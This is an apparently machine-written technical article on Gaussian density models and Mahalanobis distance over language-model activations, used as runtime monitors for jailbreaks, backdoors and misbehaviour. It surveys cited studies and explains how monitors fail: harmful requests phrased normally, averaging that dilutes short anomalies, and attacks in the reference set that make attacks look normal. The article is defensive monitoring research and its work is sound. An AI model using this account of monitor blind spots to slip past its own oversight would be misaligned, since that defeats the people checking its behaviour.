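# Density models of neural activations as runtime safety monitors

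## From activations to an anomaly score

A density model of neural activations is a statistical description of the values a neural network computes internally during normal use. It can serve as a runtime safety monitor, a check that runs alongside the network while people are using it. For each new input, the monitor measures how well the network's internal values fit the description and raises an alarm when they fit badly. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to specify in advance what a failure looks like, but this also causes many of its problems.

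### What the monitor reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately.

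The usual picture of how these parts communicate comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every part reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back into it. At any depth, a token's residual stream is therefore its original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This vector has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

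An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer, for one token or one input. Monitors usually take it from the residual stream, which carries everything that later layers receive from earlier ones. A single number in that vector need not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So a monitor has to model the vector as a whole, including how its numbers vary together.

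### Five steps

Suppose a company wants to know when the model behind its writing assistant is doing something unusual. Building and running a monitor to detect this takes five steps.

1. Record. The company picks a reference set of conversations that it takes as normal, runs them through the model and saves an activation for each. It has to choose a layer and a token. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, recorded the residual stream at the last token of the model's response, at a layer between the 20th and the 30th depending on the model, for a pool of about 206,000 safe examples per model.
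2. Fit. The company fits a density model *p* to the saved vectors, so that *p* is high where normal activations are common and low where they are rare. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions.
3. Score. When a new input *x* arrives, the model processes it as usual and the monitor takes its activation *a*(*x*). A natural anomaly score is *s*(*x*) = −log *p*(*a*(*x*)). The minus sign makes the score larger when the fit is worse. With a Gaussian, this ranks inputs by their Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, corrected for correlations.
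4. Compare. The monitor raises an alarm if *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. The company sets τ on a calibration set of further normal conversations that played no part in the fit. If it can live with false alarms on 1% of normal traffic, it puts τ where 1% of the calibration scores lie above it.
5. Respond. An alarm can block the answer, call in a human reviewer or send the conversation to a slower and more careful model.

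Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, carried out the first three steps. They measured how well the scores ranked the test cases, without setting a threshold. They trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt named one type of character ("Alice") and to follow a faulty rule when it named another ("Bob"). They fitted their detectors only to easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob answers among harder questions of both kinds. The detectors did this very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues envisioned investigating the flagged episodes or dropping them from training.

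### Why model what is normal

The obvious alternative is a supervised probe, a detector trained on activations from examples of the thing one fears. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers collected prompts labeled harmful or harmless and trained a small classifier to predict the label from activations in a middle layer of Gemini. Running the probe adds very little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

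A guard model is a separate language model that labels conversations safe or unsafe based on their text, without using the activations. It can apply a much wider understanding of language to the task, but it is expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

Probes and guard models can detect the kinds of failure in their training data but may detect little else. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections, but it recognised just 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. They then replaced the harmful part of harmful requests, for example changing a question about making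 a bomb into one about making bread. Probes trained on the originals still flagged most of the harmless versions, because they had learned the form of the requests and certain trigger words more than the meaning.

Guard models can fail in a similar way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public benchmarks but 33.8% on 145 newly written prompts that disguised their requests with professional language. Better training data helps, and the probes in Wang and colleagues' test were trained on a narrow range of data. But Kramár and colleagues used far more varied data and could still only partly fix the problems caused by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and long conversations.

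Developers can train a density model without deciding which failures to collect. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters because new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and a detector trained only on safe data cannot be biased towards past attacks. Developers still need some examples of failure to test the monitor, but to build it they need only a good sample of normal use, though collecting that sample has its own difficulties.

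### Where the idea came from

People using neural networks in industrial plants faced this problem in the 1990s. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* treated inputs that differ from the training data as an important source of network errors. Bishop developed a numerical measure of novelty and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In that setting, a novel input was a problem in itself because the network might well get it wrong.

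Later work applied the idea to activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) did so in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, because an image classifier can be very confident about a picture unlike anything it has learned to classify. Without retraining the classifier, they fitted a Gaussian to its activations for each class of image, with one covariance matrix for all the classes. Their anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

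In 2022, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the idea a different purpose in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal the information it holds internally. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI model that very accurately predicts what the cameras will record over the next hour. The model predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. This could be because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a convincing fake, which would produce exactly the same pictures.

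The pictures look the same whether or not the diamond was stolen, but the model reaches its prediction differently in the two cases. Normally the image stays the same because the diamond is still there, whereas in a theft it stays the same because the thief has arranged it. Christiano proposed finding an explanation for the model's usual prediction, using cases without tampering, and then asking of each new case whether the diamond appears "for the normal reason". An anomaly in this sense is a change in how the model processes an input, which can happen when the input looks ordinary and need not happen when it looks strange. The post suggests backdoors as a clean test, in which someone trains a hidden behaviour into a model and the detector has to notice the inputs that trigger it.

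ARC did not yet have a satisfactory definition of "explanation", and a density model does not supply one. It is a much cruder tool that captures where activations usually fall. Using it to detect anomalies assumes that a different mechanism will produce activations somewhere else. Johnston and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, hypothesizing that anomalous examples make the network behave in ways that are statistical outliers.

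### Two assumptions

This kind of monitor is useful only if bad behaviour produces unusual activations and most unusual activations are worth reviewing, but either assumption can be wrong.

A fraudster might ask the writing assistant for a short, polite email inviting bank customers to confirm their account details. Bank employees ask for almost the same email. The wording is ordinary and the model processes the request as usual, so the activation is unlikely to land far from the reference set.

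Saghir (2026) measured the same failure on hateful tweets in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. Saghir summarised how activations change from layer to layer in a small language model, fitted a distance score to harmless text, and compared tweets of similar length. A randomly chosen hateful tweet scored as more anomalous than a randomly chosen harmless one only 44.4% of the time, which is below chance. A classifier trained with labels did better than chance on the same features, so they did contain information that helps separate the two groups. The hateful tweets were centred farther from the reference mean than the harmless ones, but they were also packed more tightly around their own centre, and many of them ended up closer to the mean than harmless tweets did. This shows that a group can be distinguishable from harmless text even when many of its members are close to the reference mean.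 However, the model was small, the features were unusual, and the same score did tend to rank spam as more anomalous than harmless messages.

An anomaly score can also flag inputs that are rare but harmless. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a monitor on Gemma 2 9B that combined a guard model with a Mahalanobis score, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms on normal conversations. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. However, adding the Mahalanobis score also raised the share of misaligned conversations caught from 38.8% to 44.8%.

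Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many bad conversations as before. But this fix only works for gaps in the reference set that someone has thought of. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the reference set, and it may be harmless. Christiano's post describes a similar problem. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the training cases, a clever new defence against robbers is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to be safe, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering.

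### AUROC and recall

Saghir's comparison of random pairs is the standard measure in this field, the AUROC. It is the probability that a random bad example scores above a random normal one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

Here *S*⁺ is the score of a bad example and *S*⁻ that of a normal one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that normal examples tend to score higher than bad ones, as happened with the tweets at 0.444. The formula contains no threshold, but an operator has to pick one, and then cares about the false positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, and recall, which is the share of bad inputs that do.

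A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose two monitors score the same five normal and five bad inputs.

| | Normal inputs | Bad inputs | AUROC | Recall, no false alarms | Recall, one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 0.84 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Monitor B | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.84 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

There are 25 ways to pair a bad input with a normal one. With monitor A, the bad inputs that score 5, 6, 7 and 8 each outscore four normal inputs, and the one that scores 10 outscores all five. The bad input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, or 0.84. With monitor B, four bad inputs outscore all five normal ones and the last outscores only one, which also makes 21. But if the operator tolerates no false alarms, monitor A catches one bad input and monitor B catches four. Monitor A catches fewer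 because one odd but harmless input scores 9, so the alarm threshold has to be set above the scores of four bad inputs.

Real services operate at low false positive rates. On a million normal conversations a day, a 5% false positive rate means 50,000 false alarms. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. It gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so a monitor could catch nothing until its false positive rate reached 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

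The gap is large in practice too. On Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.913 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.972 for a supervised probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. But at a 5% false positive rate, the Mahalanobis score caught 40.9% of the unsafe cases and the probe caught 90.5%. Similarly, Lee and colleagues used an image classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles to detect pictures of house numbers. The classifier's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.899 but caught only 32.5% of the house numbers at a 5% false positive rate. Their full Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.991 and caught 96.4% at the same rate.

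Supervised monitors can also have a high AUROC but miss many bad cases when false alarms are kept low. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that used activations and visible text to detect high-stakes inputs. Its AUROC was 0.957, but at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms, it detected 64.2% of the high-stakes inputs. Another monitor used an AI agent's activations just after the agent encountered a planted instruction to predict whether it would follow that instruction. This monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but detected none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% setting. That setting was strict because each case grouped ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted toward the limit. The number of bad cases was also slightly below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

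## Choosing what to record and what counts as normal

Before fitting a density model, developers have to pick a layer, a token position and a type of vector, and decide which conversations count as normal. These choices limit what any model can detect.

What a monitor records can matter more than how it scores the data. Johnston and colleagues scored the same activations in two ways, by Mahalanobis distance and by how isolated a point is compared with its nearest neighbours. The two detectors did well and badly on nearly the same tasks and layers, and their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97. When they applied the neighbour method to estimates of how much each attention head influenced the answer, its correlation with the Mahalanobis detector was only 0.60.

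### Which layer

Researchers usually record from the middle of the network onwards, because early layers mostly reflect surface features of the text. The last layers can also be a poor choice. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looked for backdoors by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It used the middle layer because late layers were less helpful, probably because they are closely tied to the model's choice of next word.

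Recording one layer may be enough to detect some failures. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor was equally detectable at every layer from 14 to 26, possibly because the residual stream carries the signal forward. However, the best single feature caught only 25% of the backdoor activations.

Other results favour monitoring several layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found the backdoor signal in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, and therefore monitors all of them. The best layer can also depend on the anomaly. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) added artificial marks to medical images and found that different marks were easiest to detect at different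 layers.

In Johnston and colleagues' results, the choice of layers affected how well the Mahalanobis score detected anomalies. On modular addition with Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC averaged 0.867 across single layers and was 0.964 when they combined the layers. Layer 10 alone reached 1.000, but they needed labelled anomalies to find that out.

Some detectors use labelled attacks to choose layers. *TrajGuard* (2026) picks eight layers using known jailbreaks, and *DUP* (2025) picks those that best separate the classes in its data. The jailbreaks *TrajGuard* uses to choose layers share no prompts or attack templates with those it uses for testing. This makes the test fairer, but the choice of layers may still favour attacks that resemble known ones. Developers can avoid that bias by combining all the layers, though this requires recording more activations.

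### Which token

Recording at the last token of the prompt lets the monitor raise an alarm before the model has written anything, but it misses whatever goes wrong later. Recording at the last token of the response covers the whole exchange, but by then the answer is complete. *TrajGuard* scores activations while the model is writing, so an answer can be stopped partway through. However, scoring every token gives a normal conversation many chances to trigger a false alarm. *Watch the Weights* avoided scoring all tokens because a few have enormous activations that distort the results.

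A common alternative is to average activations over tokens. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) averaged the final-layer activations and fitted a Gaussian to the averages. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, averages the activations from the second-to-last layer.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* compared these options in its combined monitor. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the guard model raised recall from 38.8% to 44.8% when the score used the guard model's last token, but only to 39.3% when it used the average over tokens. In a model of this type, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so only the last token can reflect the whole conversation. The guard model had also learned to make its safe-or-unsafe decision at that token.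 With activations from the original pretrained model, the last token did no better than the average.

### How averaging can erase an anomaly

Averaging activations over an answer dilutes a short anomaly. If 4 tokens in a 400-token answer each lie five standard deviations from normal in the same direction, the average moves by 4 × 5 / 400 = 0.05 of a single token's standard deviation. If tokens vary independently, the averages of normal 400-token answers have a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05 in the same units. So the four very unusual tokens move the average by just one of its own standard deviations, which is unremarkable.

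This problem arose in the same benchmark with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Very few of the tokens are surprising, so the error barely changes the average over the conversation.

Averaging can also remove the signal completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which every sequence has two tokens and every activation has two numbers.

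- In a normal sequence, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), so their average is near (0, 0).
- In an abnormal sequence, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and their average is also near (0, 0).

The random scatter around these points is the same in both cases, so the averages have the same distribution. Any density model fitted to the averages, however flexible, would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though the individual tokens are easy to tell apart.

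Hofmann and colleagues' remedy is attention pooling, which replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The method learns a vector *w* and gives the token with activation *z*ₛ the weight

*p*ₛ = exp(β *w*·*z*ₛ) / Σₜ exp(β *w*·*z*ₜ)

Here β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens whose activations point in the direction of *w*. The pooled vector is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. Suppose *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a normal sequence, *w*·*z* is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the first gets 98% of the weight and the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). In an abnormal sequence, *w*·*z* is 0 for both tokens, so they get equal weight and the pooled vector is (0, 0). The two pooled vectors are now far apart. The researchers based the weights in their own two-dimensional demonstration on distance from *w* instead, which also separated the sequences perfectly.

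The full method can learn many such vectors from normal text alone. For each one, it pools the new input's tokens and all the tokens in the reference set in the same way, then compares the two results along *w*. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences. If β is 0, every token gets the same weight. If there are also as many vectors as dimensions, the score becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance of the average.

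Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on text from sources unlike the model's training data. The table gives averages over several such sources, using activations from the input text.

| Model's task | Mahalanobis on averages: AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | AP-OOD: AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 0.884 | 60.3% | 0.989 | 95.3% |
| English–French translation | 0.710 | 19.5% | 0.748 | 24.8% |
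| General language modelling | 0.678 | 23.9% | 0.867 | 44.2% |

Most of the gain on summaries came from the weighting. Setting β to 0 and leaving the other settings unchanged lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.841. On general language modelling, the AUROC for posts from the forum 4chan rose from 0.353 to 0.880, but AP-OOD still caught only 11.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate. The researchers also chose β and the number of vectors using a validation set of outliers, so the method did need some abnormal text. None of these tests involved misbehaviour by the model.

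A simpler way to limit dilution is to average only the most unusual tokens. *TMT* (2026), a backdoor detector for models that control robots, averages the *K* largest token errors.

### Which vector

The raw activation includes everything in the residual stream, much of which may be unrelated to the failure. *TMT* and *DUP* also use the change from one layer to the next, which isolates what a single layer added.

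A more elaborate approach splits the activation into parts and monitors one of them. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request. It divides a prompt into a goal (what the user wants) and a framing (how the user presents it). For example, someone who wants to cheat in an online exam might ask for a film scene in which one student explains cheating software to another. The goal is the same as in a direct request, so the researchers look for the attack in the framing.

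To separate a prompt's goal from its framing, they used GPT-4.1 to write prompts with the same goal and different framings, and prompts with the same framing and different goals. This gave them 6,269 prompts and more than 86,000 matching pairs of each type. They then trained a small network to turn an activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. The training brings goal vectors together when prompts share a goal, and does the same for framings. It also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires them to jointly reconstruct the original activation.

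The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. Its reference set is about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales their framing vectors so that every direction has the same variance, then drops the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variation. A prompt's anomaly score is the squared length of what remains of its vector, so a prompt scores highly if its framing varies in ways that harmless framings rarely do. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores.

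The version of FrameShield that uses the last layer was more accurate than JBShield, an earlier activation-based jailbreak detector, on seven of eight models. Another version, whose layer was selected using 125 harmful and 125 harmless prompts, beat JBShield on all eight, with accuracies of 0.74 to 0.94 compared with JBShield's 0.59 to 0.75. But when the test prompts had goals from categories missing from the reference set, this second version's accuracy fell on five models and rose on three. The largest drop was on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.94 to 0.65.

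It is hard to tell how much the splitting helped, because Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with other detectors but not with the same score applied to the whole activation. The separation was also far from complete. In Llama-3-8B, the framing of a prompt explained 22% of the variance in the framing vector, but the goal explained 18%. Framing can also reveal only so much, since a novelist may have an honest reason to ask for the same film scene.

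### Building the reference set

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines normal behaviour using a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. For a density model, these examples also have to match deployment traffic in language, topic, length and format. Otherwise the monitor may flag harmless inputs just because they differ from the trusted set, as happened with the Swahili conversations. Even a change of publisher can matter. In Hofmann and colleagues' summarisation test, articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* counted as anomalies for a model trained on BBC articles.

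Matching is especially difficult when people can only verify the easy cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) imitates this situation by fitting a detector to easy questions and testing it on hard ones. Johnston and colleagues did the same, but in one set of science questions, over 99% of the easy questions unintentionally had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". This change in answers may partly explain why the detectors for Mistral 7B had an average AUROC of just 0.524 on this set, even though normal and anomalous activations were fairly well separated.

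A detail that never varies in the reference set can also cause problems. In the original version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by flagging prompts without it. Johnston and colleagues introduced 16 names for each type of character and used different ones for fitting and testing. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector then did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

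The most direct way to match deployment traffic is to sample it. *Watch the Weights* calibrated one of its comparison methods on 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But real traffic can contain attacks and failures that nobody has noticed, and a density model fitted to that traffic will treat them as normal.

A few attacks in the reference set can make attacks look much less unusual. Suppose that normal activations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and that 2% of the reference set consists of attacks centred 10 standard deviations away. A share ε of the data centred a distance *d* from the rest adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance, so here the variance rises by 1.96 to 2.96. The mean also moves 0.2 towards the attacks. A typical attack is then 9.8/√2.96 ≈ 5.7 standard deviations from the mean, down from 10.

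The fix for the Swahili false alarms shows the same danger. If 20 harmless conversations can make a monitor accept most others like them, 20 unnoticed attacks of one type might do the same for that type. Developers can screen the reference set with a guard model, but the failures it misses will remain, and those are the ones they most need the density model to catch. People can find some of these by checking a sample, especially of the conversations with the highest anomaly scores.

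The calibration set has to be separate from the reference set because a model can fit its reference set too closely. When Hofmann and colleagues trained some versions of AP-OOD on just 10,000 sequences, those sequences had much smaller distances than new normal ones. A threshold based on those distances would be too low and cause extra false alarms. The split should also keep near-copies, such as conversations built from the same template, in the same set, because otherwise the calibration set is not really new.

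### Using unlabelled traffic

Once a model is in use, its developers have trusted examples and a growing number of unlabelled conversations. Johnston and colleagues tested detectors with and without access to the unlabelled data. They liken fitting on trusted data alone to a high-stakes situation, in which the monitor has to catch a failure the first time it happens. Adding unlabelled data suits a setting where some failures are tolerable and developers can use them to improve the detector.

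The unlabelled data should be kept separate from the reference set, because any attacks added to that set would count as normal. Johnston and colleagues' most successful method compares the two sets. It rescales the unlabelled activations using the transformation that gives the trusted data equal variance in every direction, then looks for directions in which the unlabelled data vary more. The score combines the usual Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of greatest extra variance.

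This method had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the best detectors fitted to trusted data alone reached 0.852 and 0.762. But two other methods that used unlabelled data did worse on Mistral than the best trusted-data detector, reaching 0.828 and 0.778.

Anomalies were also common in the unlabelled data, which makes the problem easier than it would be in most deployments. If half of all inputs lie three standard deviations from the rest along one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 3.25. If only one input in 10,000 does, it rises to about 1.0009, which would be very hard to notice. A popular new topic could easily add more variance than that, so developers would still have to read some of the conversations to learn what had changed.

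## Fitting a Gaussian and measuring Mahalanobis distance

Fitting a Gaussian to the reference set takes two calculations. The mean μ is the average of the reference activations. The covariance matrix *S* records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For *n* reference activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ,

μ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − μ)(*a*ᵢ − μ)ᵀ

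In *d* dimensions, the Gaussian with this mean and covariance has the density

*p*(*a*) = (2π)^(−*d*/2) · |*S*|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (*a* − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

where |*S*| is the determinant of *S*. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the anomaly score:

−log *p*(*a*) = ½ (*a* − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − μ) + constant

The constant is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. The rest is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*² = (*a* − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − μ), so the activations with the lowest density are the ones with the largest distance.

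Suppose activations have two coordinates, which vary independently around (0, 0) with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Then *D*² = *x*²/100 + *y*². The point (10, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 and (0, 5) has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, even though (10, 0) is farther from the mean in ordinary distance. This is because a deviation of 10 is routine in the first coordinate, but a deviation of 5 is extremely rare in the second.

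Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9.

In higher dimensions, *D*² is a sum with one term for each of *d* perpendicular directions. Each term is the squared deviation in that direction divided by the variance there. For a normal input each term averages 1, so with 4,096 dimensions *D*² is typically about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90 if the data are Gaussian. An activation that lies 10 standard deviations out in a single direction adds only about 100 to this total, so it would barely stand out, even though a check on that direction alone would catch it.

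### Choosing a kind of Gaussian

A single Gaussian suits a reference set that forms one cloud, as it might for a model used for one narrow task. It works badly when activations from normal use form separate clusters. If half of the activations lie near −10 in some direction and half near 10, the mean is 0, and an activation at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though no normal activation is near it.

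If developers have labels for the clusters, they can fit one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance matrix, as Lee and colleagues did for images. Sharing the covariance lets every class contribute to the estimate, which helps when some classes have few examples, but it assumes that the clusters have the same shape. *AdaptiveGuard* uses two classes, safe and unsafe, and treats an input as OOD if it is far from both. An input close to known unsafe examples gets a low anomaly score, so the filter needs another way to detect it.

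A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, does not need labels because the fitting procedure finds the clusters. On the five larger language models that Chen and colleagues tested, a mixture had an average AUROC of 0.903, barely above the 0.893 of a single Gaussian. But at a 5% false positive rate, its average recall was 60.7%, compared with 47.7% for the single Gaussian. The gain was uneven, and on Llama 3 8B the mixture caught slightly fewer unsafe cases.

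The simplest option is a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and ignores correlations. With 4,096 coordinates, it requires estimating 4,096 variances instead of about 8.4 million variances and covariances, which helps when reference data are scarce. But a diagonal model cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the correlated example above, it would give both (2, 2) and (2, −2) a distance of 2.8. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* applies a diagonal score to the change from one layer to the next.

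### Subtracting a background

Mahalanobis distance is worse at detecting outliers that resemble the reference set than those that look nothing like it. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why, using a classifier for small photographs in 100 categories and outliers from 10 other categories. The outliers deviated more than normal images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but about as much in all the others. Those other directions made up much of the total distance, which made the difference hard to detect.

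Their remedy is to fit a second, background Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class. If *D*ₖ is the distance to class *k* and *D*₀ is the distance under the background Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis score is

min over *k* of (*D*ₖ² − *D*₀²)

Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute about equally to both distances, so their contributions largely cancel when one distance is subtracted from the other. The score amounts to a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the activation is under a class's Gaussian than under the background Gaussian. In a simulation where the outliers differed from normal data in only one dimension, subtracting the background distance raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 1.

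The gains on real data depended on the model, as these AUROCs from Ren and colleagues' tests show.

| Data | Model | Standard distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 categories against 10 others | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Genomic sequences | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| User requests within or outside a system's scope | BERT, before fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.920 |
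| User requests within or outside a system's scope | BERT, after fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on the in-scope requests removed most of the unhelpful directions, so the background had little left to correct.

Low-variance directions can carry useful signal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* found the clearest signs of misbehaviour in them, because normal inputs hardly vary there. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) recomputed the Mahalanobis score for several image models using only some of the directions. Some models needed just a few high-variance directions, while one did best with mainly low-variance ones. Developers therefore cannot safely discard either kind without testing.

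The relative score also needs classes. If a monitor has one reference set and one Gaussian, the class and background models are identical, so the relative score is always zero. Developers then need a different background model. They can fit one to other data, such as a broad collection of text, or fit a simpler model, such as a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, to the same reference set.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applied an early version of this idea to a chat assistant, using a simplified relative distance to reject strange or harmful requests. The method measured how far a request's activations lay from those of ordinary requests for help, and it outperformed the standard distance at every layer and model size tested. Johnston and colleagues tried it on their quirky models but dropped it after it performed poorly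 compared with the standard distance. They note that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also reported poor results with it.

### When activations are not Gaussian

You can compute a mean and a covariance for any set of activations, even if they aren't Gaussian. One way to check whether they are is to measure their lengths. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, almost all vectors have nearly the same length, because random variation in so many coordinates averages out. With 1,024 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the typical length is 32, give or take about 0.7.

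In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the lengths of real activations with those of random samples from the Gaussians they had fitted. They used SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024-dimensional activations. The real lengths varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were far more common than in a Gaussian. The activations' values along individual directions also had heavy tails.

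The classes also differed in how widely their activations spread, so one shared covariance matrix fitted them poorly. Müller and Hein measured the mismatch as the average squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B but only 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe. The second model's activations were close to Gaussian.

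Detection results reflected this difference. On NINCO, a set of outlier images checked by hand, the Mahalanobis score's recall at a 5% false positive rate was 68.7% with the augreg model and 41.8% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

With SwinV2-B, longer activations got higher anomaly scores whether or not the image was an outlier. To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied only the outliers' activations by a constant. Doubling their length made all the outliers detectable, while halving it or shrinking it to zero made them all look normal. The region around the origin counted as normal even though the method is supposed to describe tight clusters around the class means.

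For example, suppose normal activations fall equally often at (2, 0.2), (2, −0.2), (20, 2) and (20, −2). They all point in nearly the same direction, but half are ten times as long as the other half. The mean is (11, 0), and the standard deviations are 9 and about 1.4. An outlier at (1.4, 1.4) points in a very different direction, yet its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.5. The long normal activations have a distance of 1.7, so half of the normal data looks more anomalous than the outlier.

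### Scaling activations to unit length

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every activation by its length before doing anything else:

*â* = *a* / ‖*a*‖

They compute the class means and shared covariance from the scaled activations, and scale each new activation the same way before scoring it. After scaling, every normal activation in the small example has a second coordinate of about 0.1 or −0.1, while the outlier's is 0.7, so the outlier is seven standard deviations from the mean in this coordinate alone.

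On SwinV2-B, scaling made the activations closer to Gaussian and cut the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12. It also raised recall on NINCO from 41.8% to 68.7%, the same as the augreg model achieved without scaling. The researchers then tested 44 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows average recall at a 5% false positive rate.

| Score | Five outlier sets | NINCO alone |
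|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 57.5% | 46.2% |
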